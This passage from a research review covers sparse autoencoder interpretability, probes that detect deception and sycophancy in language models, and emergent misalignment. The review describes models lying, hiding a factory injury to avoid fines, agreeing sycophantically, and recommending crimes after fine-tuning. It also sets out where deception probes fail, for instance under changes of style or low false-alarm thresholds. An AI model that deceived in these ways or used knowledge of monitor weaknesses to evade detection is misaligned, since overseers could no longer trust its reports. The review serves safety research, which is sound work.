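Leask and colleagues tested whether latents divide further by training a second SAE on the directions in the first one's dictionary. This meta-SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to describe each of the first SAE's 49,152 latents. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into entries for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital "E".

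GPT-4o-mini could often identify a latent from descriptions of these parts. It picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-SAE's latents also resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Large SAEs therefore seem to contain latents that combine what smaller SAEs represent separately.

However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation among the directions, so the Einstein latent may contain something specific to Einstein. Absorption could also explain some of the parts. For example, the entry for a capital "E" could be there because the Einstein latent absorbed a first-letter feature, as "short" did.

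### Do different training runs agree?

Researchers can train several SAEs on the same activations from different random starting weights and compare the results. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize their average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. Only 42% of latents were shared in a small model, Pythia 160M, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary was larger. Many unshared latents were still easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations.

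In a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, and a latent had a counterpart in another run about 75% of the time on average, though their matching rule was looser because it compared only decoder directions. About half the latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents mostly responded to fragments of words or punctuation, and removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones. The stable latents more often responded to phrases and broader meanings. A latent for honesty would presumably be more like these, but the study did not examine traits.

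Agreement also depends on the type of SAE. In this table, a stable latent reappears in at least 95% of runs and an unstable one in at most 5%. The four SAEs use a similar number of latents at a time.

| Type of SAE | Variation explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the sum of values | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
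| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, the SAEs that rebuilt activations more accurately were less consistent from run to run. About 8% of the latents in a TopK SAE were still unstable even after training on 10 billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents from different runs covered much the same part of activation space, even though individual latents did not match. They reproduced this in a simulation with 100 features, 20 of which lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time. The runs seem to have found the right plane but divided it differently. In GPT-2, however, the unstable latents spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, a much looser grouping than a plane.

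### How an SAE breaks up a curve

A curved concept can produce the same kind of disagreement. Suppose a concept's activations lie evenly around a circle. Three latents pointing at 0°, 120° and 240° can rebuild any point on the circle with at most two active at a time. Latents at 60°, 180° and 300° do so equally well. If two training runs found these two solutions, each latent would have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with its closest counterpart in the other run, so no latents would count as shared under the usual threshold of 0.7.

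Steering with one of these latents can also push an activation off the circle. For example, starting from the point at 0° and adding 3 units along the latent at 120° gives a point 2.65 from the centre. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that steering with single latents is often brittle because it pushes activations off the concept's manifold in this way.

They describe three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, the same small group of latents is active everywhere on the manifold, and their values give the position on it. In shattering, different latents cover different stretches, with little overlap. In dilution, many redundant latents overlap, and no small group is enough to represent the manifold. They prove that an ideal decoder achieves capture if the reconstruction is accurate, a group of k latents spans the manifold's k-dimensional subspace, and the cosine between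 any two latents is below 1/(2k − 1). For a flat circle, k is 2, so the limit is 1/3.

Bhalla and colleagues tested this on 48 artificial manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, in 128 dimensions. Each activation combined a few manifolds, and the researchers varied how many latents the SAE could use. The SAE captured the manifolds best with about four active latents. With fewer, the manifolds shattered, and with more, they became diluted.

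In Llama 3.1 8B, five types of SAE all spread manifolds over many more latents than the manifolds had dimensions, which is dilution. For calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit and were therefore active for every tenth year. Others responded to the decade, so neither kind represents the year by itself.

Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents by fitting a statistical model of which ones switch on together and which exclude each other. The model recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, but comparing the latents' directions by cosine similarity did not reveal such groups. Latents for one trait could therefore point in unrelated directions and still belong to the same group.

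A trait can be unstable without being curved. The 20 features in the simulation by Gerasimov and colleagues were ordinary directions, and they were unstable only because they were crowded into a plane.

### How trait vectors decompose

Feeding a trait vector into an SAE to find its parts gives misleading results, as Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* They tested a difference-in-means vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B. The most active latent had a value of 95.0, compared with 89.1 when the input was all zeros. For the second most active, the values were 36.3 and 35.9. The output mostly reflected b_enc, a constant the SAE had learned for ordinary activations, which are much longer than the steering vector. Lengthening the vector didn't solve the problem, because subtracting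 one average from another had removed a component that nearly all activations share and that b_enc offsets.

Representing a trait vector also requires negative latent values, which an SAE cannot produce. Of the latents that were active on either set of prompts, 51% were more active on the prompts without corrigibility. The SAE set these latents to zero when applied to the vector. It also activated a latent that was rarely active on any of the prompts, because that latent pointed nearly opposite to one that should have had a negative value. Mayne and colleagues suggest running the SAE on the original activations for both sets of prompts, then subtracting one set of latent values from the other.

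A later paper, *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026), compares latents on the two sets of examples in this way to rank those that promote or suppress each personality trait. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, trained linear probes on latents to predict five traits of AI agents, then converted each probe's weights into a steering vector. These vectors give an idea of how widely a trait can spread across latents, though they are not persona vectors. The table shows how many of the 16,384 latents accounted for a given share of each vector's squared length.

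| Trait | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 48 | 315 |
| Deference | 70 | 453 |
| Persistence | 77 | 439 |
| Risk calibration | 83 | 529 |
| Eagerness to use tools | 113 | 595 |

These numbers don't measure how many parts a trait has. The kind of probe Yap used tends to spread weight over latents that are active together, so another kind might have used far fewer. Yap also did not examine which inputs activate the latents. Some latents may not affect the trait at all. The risk-calibration probe predicted its trait about as well as the tool-use probe did, but steering with the risk-calibration vector only suppressed the agent's activity.

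*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared whole characters, using Gemma-3-4B as the default assistant, in four roles and as a storyteller. Each latent was tested by steering with it. After filtering, 108, 225 and 196 latents remained at an early, a middle and a late layer. The assistant and the roles shared 30, 44 and 24 of these, while the assistant and the storyteller shared only 1, 7 and 4. One early latent made the roles keep asking whether they could help, without changing who they claimed to be. Others made the assistant interrupt the role. Steering can therefore separate offering help from being the assistant, though the steering was strong, at twice each latent's highest recorded value.

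A trait spread over many latents can still have a single direction. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) scores sycophancy as the sum of several latents' values. While a latent is active, its value is a weighted sum of the activation's components plus a constant. The total has the same form as long as the same latents stay active, so it measures the activation along one direction. That direction changes only when a latent switches on or off.

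### Are the parts real?

If honesty splits into narrower latents, they may correspond to distinct parts of the model's computation, or they may result from the dictionary's size and sparsity. Comparing training runs helps to tell which, because a latent that appears in only one run is less likely to be something the model uses. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats agreement between runs as a precondition for recovering any true features.

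But the runs being compared must be independent. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) found that one type of SAE had appeared stable in a comparison where every run started with the same decoder. Paulo and Belrose learned that the public Gemma Scope SAEs also all started from the same random seed, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems.

A latent that appears in several independent runs can still be an artefact. Absorption lowers the loss, so training favours it in every run, and an absorbed honesty latent could reappear each time. A plausible description doesn't rule out an artefact either. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, automatic descriptions of the latents could still score highly, although few latents were stable.

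Interventions would be more informative. A researcher could take the latent for admitting mistakes, remove its component along a general honesty direction, and steer with the remainder. Chanin and colleagues similarly removed the probe's direction before ablation in their "short" example. If steering with the remainder no longer affected whether the model admitted mistakes, the latent had probably absorbed general honesty. If it still changed those admissions but not other kinds of honesty, that would be evidence that admitting mistakes is a separate part of honesty. The result should hold across dictionary sizes and at values the latent normally reaches. Fine-tuning a model to hide its own errors but remain truthful about everything else could provide another test. If the parts are real, the one for admitting mistakes should change while the others stay the same.

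### Useful dictionaries without unique units

An SAE can be useful even if its latents are not the model's own units. Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as one practical way to divide up activation space, and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. A monitor that flags dishonest replies should be judged by how many it catches on new examples. Absorption is still a problem here because it causes misses that a researcher may not expect. In the first-letter task, no SAE latent did as well as an ordinary linear probe.

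Newer designs try to reduce these problems. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries together. The first few latents must reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger group that includes them must do the same, and so on. A specific latent in a later group therefore cannot substitute for a general latent in the smallest one. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), this substantially reduces splitting and absorption but does not guarantee that the same latents recur across runs. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) found that a milder form of absorption remains, in which the general latent weakens as the specific one strengthens. *Tree SAE* (2026) points out that earlier hierarchical designs also do not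 record which specific latents belong to which general one. Such a record would help researchers tell whether a set of honesty latents is a family within the learned dictionary or a grouping they made afterwards.

Other designs replace single directions with blocks. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes an activation as

x = Σ z_g D_g + ε

where the sum runs over the few active concepts, D_g is a set of perpendicular directions for concept g, z_g is a short list of numbers giving the position within them, and ε is the error. The SAE selects whole blocks by the length of z_g, so a circle of colours can switch on as one unit. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that a penalty on individual latents encourages extra directions, and that selecting blocks removes this incentive. With latents along two perpendicular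 axes, a point at distance 1 has a penalty of 1 on either axis but 1.41 halfway between them, so adding a third latent there pays off. The length of z_g is 1 at all these points.

If honesty occupied a plane, as Bürger and colleagues found for the truth of statements, one block could hold all of it. But rotating the directions inside a block changes neither the length of z_g nor the reconstruction. The block could therefore show which plane honesty occupies, but not which direction in that plane, if any, represents honesty.

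## Is honesty one direction or several?

The truth directions in earlier sections separate true statements from false ones, but a false statement is not always dishonest. Poulis and colleagues use "truthfulness" to mean only that a statement is correct. An experiment on honesty might measure the truth of a statement, the intent to deceive, or the disposition to be honest. The table shows how the first two can differ, using answers to the question "What is the capital of Australia?" (the correct answer is Canberra).

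| Answer | What the model believes | Aim | True? | Lie? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Inform | Yes | No |
| Sydney | Sydney | Inform | No | No |
| Sydney | Canberra | Mislead | No | Yes |
| Canberra | Sydney | Mislead | Yes | Yes |

The last column follows *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), which defines lying as asserting something the model believes to be false, and a model's belief as what it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. A model can also intend to deceive without lying, for example by leaving out something important. A single answer cannot show whether a model is disposed to be honest.

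### One probe or many?

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 linear probes on Gemma 2 9B to find out what makes a deception probe work. Each probe came from a pair of opposed system prompts. The default pair told the model to pretend to be an honest person or a deceptive one. The researchers supplied the same factual sentences as the model's reply under both prompts, and the probe learned to tell which prompt the model had seen. They left out the last five tokens of each reply, so the probe might see "The blue whale is the" but not whether the sentence ended truthfully. The training therefore contrasts instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, not true statements with false ones. The researchers treat this as a contrast in intent.

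The choice of system prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, while the layer explained 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely each factor varies, so the layer's small share may partly reflect that the Gemma probes used only three layers. The small share for the set of facts is more informative, because the facts ranged from simple comparisons to chains of inference.

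Natarajan and colleagues also wrote prompts for 16 types of deception, including white lies, evasion, concealment and forgery. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of honest and deceptive replies that the model itself had written.

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Default prompts | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on examples held back from three datasets | 0.721 |
| Best deception-type probe for each dataset, chosen after testing | 0.797 |

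The last figure is an upper limit, because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset using the same results they report, so some probes will have come out best by luck. The smallest dataset has 27 honest and 27 deceptive replies, so an AUROC of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.07. If 16 probes were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would be about 0.12 too high on average. The real inflation is probably smaller, because the probes share test examples and most datasets are larger.

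Two further tests suggest that matching a probe to the type of deception helps somewhat. The probe that did best on half of a dataset also did best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The researchers also generated a new dataset for each of the 16 types. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 types, compared with about 3 by chance, and beat the default probe for 12.

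The 16 types do not necessarily have 16 separate directions, because many of their probes gave correlated scores. The scores for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had an average correlation of 0.85 with one another. Most of the other types fell into two looser groups, and only the probe for counterfeit evidence belonged to no group. Many different probes did well on several of the new datasets, which the researchers take as a sign of a shared signal for deceptive intent.

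### When a probe meets another kind of deception

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) trained probes on three kinds of deception in four Gemma 3 models. In one dataset, a system prompt told the model to answer factual questions falsely. In another, the model deceived while playing a character. In the third, the model's answer contradicted its estimated belief. The table shows the probes' AUROC in the largest model (27 billion parameters).

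| Trained on | Tested on false answers | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.00 |

Each probe was almost perfect on its own kind of deception, but most did no better than guessing on the others. An AUROC of 0.147 is far below guessing, so that probe usually gave honest replies higher deception scores than deceptive ones. Retraining the probes at the layer that suited the test dataset did not help on average, so the choice of layer does not explain the failures.

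This failure to transfer is the study's evidence against a universal direction for deception. Kumar also rejects a single direction on weaker grounds. A probe that used only the first principal component reached an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.80 on the false-answer dataset, while one that used five components reached 0.91 to 0.99. But the first principal component is the direction along which activations vary most, which need not be the direction that separates honest replies from deceptive ones. Suppose the honest activations are (10, 1) and (−10, 1), and the deceptive ones are (10, −1) and (−10, −1). The first principal component is then the first axis, where the two groups overlap completely, but the second axis alone separates them perfectly.

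Every linear probe uses a single direction, including the full probe, which scored above 0.99. The five-component probe does too, because a weighted sum of five dot products is itself a dot product with a single vector. The comparison shows that the useful direction isn't the first principal component, but it doesn't show that there are several useful directions.

Another of the study's tests has a similar problem. It randomly flipped the signs of some of the differences between deceptive and honest activations, then checked whether the original differences had a stronger leading component than the set with flipped signs. They never did. But flipping a vector's sign doesn't change its contribution to the spread along any line through the origin, since (−3)² = 3², so the test could hardly have detected a shared direction, however strong.

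### What do deception probes respond to?

Between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" replies in the false-answer dataset contained the right answer, because the model had failed to lie as instructed. The probe scored these replies just like successful lies. In the 27-billion-parameter model, its AUROC was 0.998 for failed lies and 1.000 for successful ones. This suggests that the probe detects the deceptive system prompt, or an intent that the prompt creates, rather than anything false in the reply.

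The same probe's performance also depended on style. When the system prompt also asked for a style, such as that of a pirate or a poet, the probe's average AUROC in the largest model fell to 0.485. A probe whose training data included four of the styles reached 0.983 on four others. However, this second experiment used a different layer, where a probe trained without the extra styles already scored 0.921 on the same four test styles, so the added styles account only for the rise from 0.921 to 0.983. A probe that recognised deceptive prompts in any style would also produce these results.

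*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes for truth, lies or deception on models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. It counted a reply as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as its default assistant, even if the reply fit the character. This definition doesn't measure intent, because a model playing a flat-earther at the user's request need not be trying to mislead anyone. Many probes failed, especially when the true and false answers both followed the same character prompt.

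To find out why, the researchers built three datasets, each reversing the usual link between truth and another property. In one, the model was told to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The answer "(13)" is right but breaks the formatting instruction, while "[11]" is wrong but follows it, so a probe that had learned to detect compliance would score the wrong answer as more truthful. In the second dataset, false answers were more probable than true ones, and in the third, the model's character had a false private belief. Every earlier probe failed at least one test. A new linear probe passed all three after training on simple facts and on examples where the correct answer conflicted with an instruction.

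Wording can also distort a probe's results. Al Zami and colleagues studied replies in which a model says it does not know the answer to a hazardous question. For Llama 3.3 70B, 78 lies and 112 honest replies consisted of exactly the same sentence. The researchers extracted directions from honest and deceptive role-play, using a method similar to that for persona vectors. At the middle layer, the directions separated these lies from the honest replies no better than random directions did.

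They then built a direction for knowledge by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial of knowing the answer. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in a fourth. It measures whether the model knows the answer, and the denial is a lie only when the model does. The direction would also respond when the model gave the correct answer, so it is not a direction for dishonesty.

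### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Most of these experiments involve telling the model to deceive, but the deception that matters most in practice is usually uninstructed. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two in Llama 3.1 70B. In the spontaneous setting, the system prompt gave the model a fact and a reason to hide it. One prompt described a factory where a guard failure had injured a worker and reporting it would bring heavy fines. The user then asked whether a guard failure had caused an injury. In the instructed setting, the prompt told the model either to answer honestly, to fabricate or to omit.

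The difference-in-means directions for spontaneous and instructed deception had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, measured over the tokens of the reply. The typical chance value is 0.011, so the two directions share a substantial component, but neither can fully replace the other. A probe trained on spontaneous deception classified instructed deception with 98% accuracy. The best probe trained on instructed deception reached 89% on spontaneous deception, close to the 93% of a probe trained on spontaneous deception itself. These accuracies weight honest and deceptive replies equally. However, a judge model labelled the spontaneous replies by their content, while the labels for the instructed replies came from the prompt.

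Transfer was much worse when the probes also had to classify the type of deception. Probes trained on instructed examples correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions, but almost all honest replies.

Luikham also steered each kind of prompt with vectors from both settings. The table gives the judge's average deception score, from 0 to 100, when steering towards deception.

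| Prompt | Type | No steering | Vector from instructed deception | Vector from spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to deceive | Fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
| Incentive to deceive | Omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Instruction to be honest | Fabrication | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 |
| Instruction to be honest | Omission | 1.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |

Vectors from either setting could induce deception in the other. The instructed vectors clearly worked better only for fabrication, perhaps because the model rarely fabricated without instruction, which left few examples.

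The best steering vectors came from the last token of the prompt. A probe at that token predicted spontaneous deception with only 53% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The cosine similarity between the instructed and spontaneous vectors at that token was also only 0.052 for fabrication and 0.008 for omission at layer 35, although the steering used layers 19 to 32. The best position for detecting deception therefore differs from the best position for finding a vector that controls it.

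One possible explanation is that detection depends on how much activations scatter, while steering does not. The probe's AUROC at the last prompt token was 0.604. If its scores are normally distributed, the averages for honest and deceptive cases are only 0.37 standard deviations apart, so the groups overlap heavily. But researchers can still estimate the direction of a small difference by averaging over many examples, then scale the vector to any length. Adding this vector to every token at 14 layers can have a strong effect even if the direction separates the two groups poorly.

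### Sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise

A model that knows a user is wrong but agrees anyway is lying by the definition above. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2025) compared this sycophantic agreement with sycophantic praise and with genuine agreement, where the user is right. If a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model replies "You are brilliant. I think 18-12 = 5", the reply contains both kinds of sycophancy. The main experiments used only questions that the model answered correctly when the user stated no opinion, so ignorance does not explain the false answers.

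In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. They began to separate around layer 10, and their cosine similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. It then rose moderately in the last third of the network. The direction for praise stayed nearly orthogonal to both throughout.

The three directions could also be used to steer their behaviours separately. The table shows how much each vector changed the rate of its own behaviour and of whichever other behaviour it affected more, in percentage points averaged over the layers of Qwen3-30B.

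| Steering vector | Change in its own behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Sycophantic praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |

The pattern recurred in two smaller models, although steering praise in Llama 3.1 8B also changed another behaviour by 7.9 points. On a harder set of questions about common misconceptions, the effects were weaker but still selective. However, a single "sycophancy" vector extracted from mixed examples can steer all of these behaviours, because it overlaps with the direction for each.

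Separate steering does not prove that the two kinds of agreement have separate mechanisms. Suppose the model has one direction a for agreeing with the user and another, t, for the user being right. The average activation is then a + t for genuine agreement, a − t for sycophantic agreement, −a − t for correctly disagreeing and −a + t for wrongly disagreeing. Subtracting the average of the other three cases from each kind of agreement gives vectors proportional to a + t and a − t. If a and t are orthogonal, the cosine similarity of these vectors is

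(‖a‖² − ‖t‖²) / (‖a‖² + ‖t‖²)

In early layers, where the model does not yet represent whether the user is right, t is small and the cosine is close to 1. The cosine falls to 0 once t is as long as a, which matches the measured fall from 0.99 to 0.07. Selective steering is also consistent with this account, because adding a − t pushes the model both to agree and to represent the user's claim as false. If the claim is false, only the push to agree changes anything, but if it is true, the two effects oppose each other. The two kinds of agreement could therefore be combinations of the same two parts and still be steered independently.

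Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found evidence that one of these parts is shared more widely. The study looked at attention heads, the small units that make up the attention part of each layer. Across twelve models, a median of 67% of the heads that responded most to whether a user's opinion was right were also among those that responded most to whether an isolated statement was true. Many of the same heads also responded when the model was told to lie.

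Disabling the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised the rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging statements stayed at about 70%. The heads therefore help the model resist a mistaken user, but it can judge facts without them. When the user gave an opinion on a question with no right answer, many of the same heads were active but wrote along a direction nearly orthogonal to the one for factual correctness. Pandey concludes that a model can use the same components for several behaviours and still represent them along different directions.

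Sycophancy may also divide by motive. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, prompted a Gemma 2 model to agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. Linear probes distinguished the three perfectly, which is unsurprising because each had a different system prompt. The three shared a dominant direction and differed only in weaker components. Adding the directions for warmth or approval-seeking to a neutral run reproduced most of the matching behaviour, but removing the directions for any of the three motives from a sycophantic run had little effect, so the model does not depend on them.

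### Several mechanisms, narrow datasets or a broad word?

A deception probe trained on one dataset might fail on another because the model has several mechanisms for deception, because each dataset shows only part of a single mechanism, or because "deception" covers several behaviours that a single mechanism would not be expected to produce.

A probe trained on a narrow dataset can miss a direction that is common to several datasets, as happened when probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. Suppose lying changes activations by (1, 2) in one dataset and by (1, −2) in another. A probe that learns the direction of (1, 2) has a dot product of −3 with the change in the other dataset, so it ranks lies below honest replies there, although the first axis would separate the two in both datasets. An AUROC as low as 0.147 is therefore compatible with a shared direction.

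Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found another common direction that transfer tests missed, this time in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics transferred well among these domains but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. They did equally badly on a dataset in which the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement counts as the lie. Yet a single probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one. The researchers conclude that general and domain-specific directions coexist, and that failed transfer does not rule out a general one.

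Finding a joint direction is weaker evidence for a single mechanism than it seems, because one can exist even when lying changes activations differently in each dataset. If lying in three datasets changed activations by (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the changes would be orthogonal, yet each would have a dot product of 1 with (1, 1, 1). Whenever the changes are linearly independent, some vector has a positive dot product with all of them. With a dozen datasets in 8,192 dimensions, such a vector almost certainly exists, although it may not separate lies from honest answers cleanly if activations vary widely along it.

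A steering experiment by Ying and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B fits this explanation. Steering along most domain-specific directions made correct answers to factual questions slightly more likely relative to wrong ones, while steering along the general direction made them slightly less likely. They suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones and that only the specific ones affect the output. But the test used only factual questions, which favours directions extracted from facts.

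Al Zami and colleagues ran a stricter test of jointly trained probes by training on all but one of several datasets and testing on the one left out, which contained a kind of deception missing from the training data. Excluding the denials of knowledge, the average AUROC in Llama 3.3 70B was about 0.92. This is good evidence that narrow training data cause many of the failures, although datasets from one benchmark may have more in common than lying. Ranking lies above honest replies, which is what AUROC measures, is also easier than catching lies without false alarms. With thresholds that flagged 1% of honest replies, none of the six detectors tested this way caught half of the lies in any model.

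Transfer between topics is a much easier test. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly identified lies about science and history in a small Qwen model. All the lies used the same template, so the probe may have learned the template rather than dishonesty.

The broad meaning of "deception" also explains other probe failures. Kumar's false-answer dataset labels replies by the model's instructions, while the contradicted-belief dataset labels them by whether the answer conflicts with the model's belief. A probe that detects instructions should fail on the second dataset even if the model has only one mechanism for lying. Natarajan and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in a test where the model plays a Boeing spokesperson. The default probe flagged a truthful answer about the company's software problems as deceptive, perhaps because telling the truth went against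 the role. The probe for overt lies classified the answer correctly.

Several mechanisms remain possible, but the direct evidence for them is weaker. The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, and vectors from one can steer the other. The two kinds of agreement can be steered separately but could still be made of the same two parts. Training may also make the representations less similar. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 before assistant training and 0.62 after it. Ying and colleagues found the same pattern in other models. The number of directions may therefore depend on the stage of training as well as on how dishonesty is defined.

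These experiments classify or change individual replies, but none measures the disposition to be honest. A probe can classify a reply after the model has started to lie, but a direction for the disposition should predict, before the reply begins, whether a model will lie when it has something to gain. The closest test is Luikham's probe at the last token of the prompt, which did barely better than chance.

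## Is there one direction for evil or misalignment?

Deception probes often fail when the kind of deception changes. Researchers have found better evidence of a general direction for malice, mostly by studying emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone did not cause it.

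Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports has since produced the same effect. These datasets may all push a model's activations along one direction. Training on malicious replies shifts activations along the evil persona vector, but this does not show that the effect depends on the same direction across datasets.

### Evidence for a shared direction

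Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared several fine-tuned versions of one model in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. For each version, they found a direction by taking the difference in means between its misaligned and aligned replies. As Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the directions from different datasets had cosines above 0.8 in all but four layers. Ablating one version's direction at every layer cut that version's misalignment from 17% to 0.25%. Ablating the same direction in two versions trained on other data removed 90% and 78% of their misalignment.

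The transfer between versions is stronger evidence than the cosines, which could reflect a tone shared by misaligned replies. But all the versions started from the same weights, so the result concerns one model's response to different data. Soligo and colleagues noted that finding one effective direction does not rule out a representation with more dimensions.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on insecure code or on wrong advice in one of eight subjects, from health to car maintenance. They steered with the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" latent, normally responds to speech by morally dubious characters. The increase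 in its activity perfectly separated misaligned models, including some trained on insecure code, from aligned ones. Steering with it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering against it made misaligned models behave better.

The other nine latents suggest that a single direction is not the whole explanation. Several concern sarcasm, and their directions are closer to the toxic persona's than chance would predict, but not identical. Steering with the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a satire latent did produce factual errors. Each dataset increased the activation of a different mixture of the ten latents, and insecure code had the most unusual mixture. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation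 in four open models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

Misalignment may also involve losing a good character. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a latent whose activity fell more than any other's in misaligned models. This latent responds to text in a tone like ChatGPT's usual explanations, and steering with it brought misalignment below 1%. Suppressing a villainous character and restoring an assistant character can therefore both improve behaviour, which is consistent with either one direction or several.

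Nadaf looked for structure shared across four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read each reply twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The reply's wording was the same both times, so any difference in activations had to come from the description. These differences gave a four-dimensional subspace for each domain. The average overlap between the subspaces was 0.51, where identical subspaces would score 1 and random ones about 0.0008.

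Removing the subspace from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace left it at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the intervention may have removed its ability to play any bad character. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. The results support the claim that a shared subspace matters while misalignment is forming, but not that a single direction carries all of it afterwards.

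### What happens when the training data are code?

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) suspected that the directions had converged because the medical, financial and sports datasets were so similar, all consisting of people asking for advice. They therefore added a dataset of insecure code and rewrote other datasets as code without changing their content. One of the rewritten datasets expresses unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on this dataset can cause misalignment although nothing in it is harmful. In the code version, the user asks for a function that returns the model's favourite music.

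| Model | Datasets compared | Mean cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
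| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

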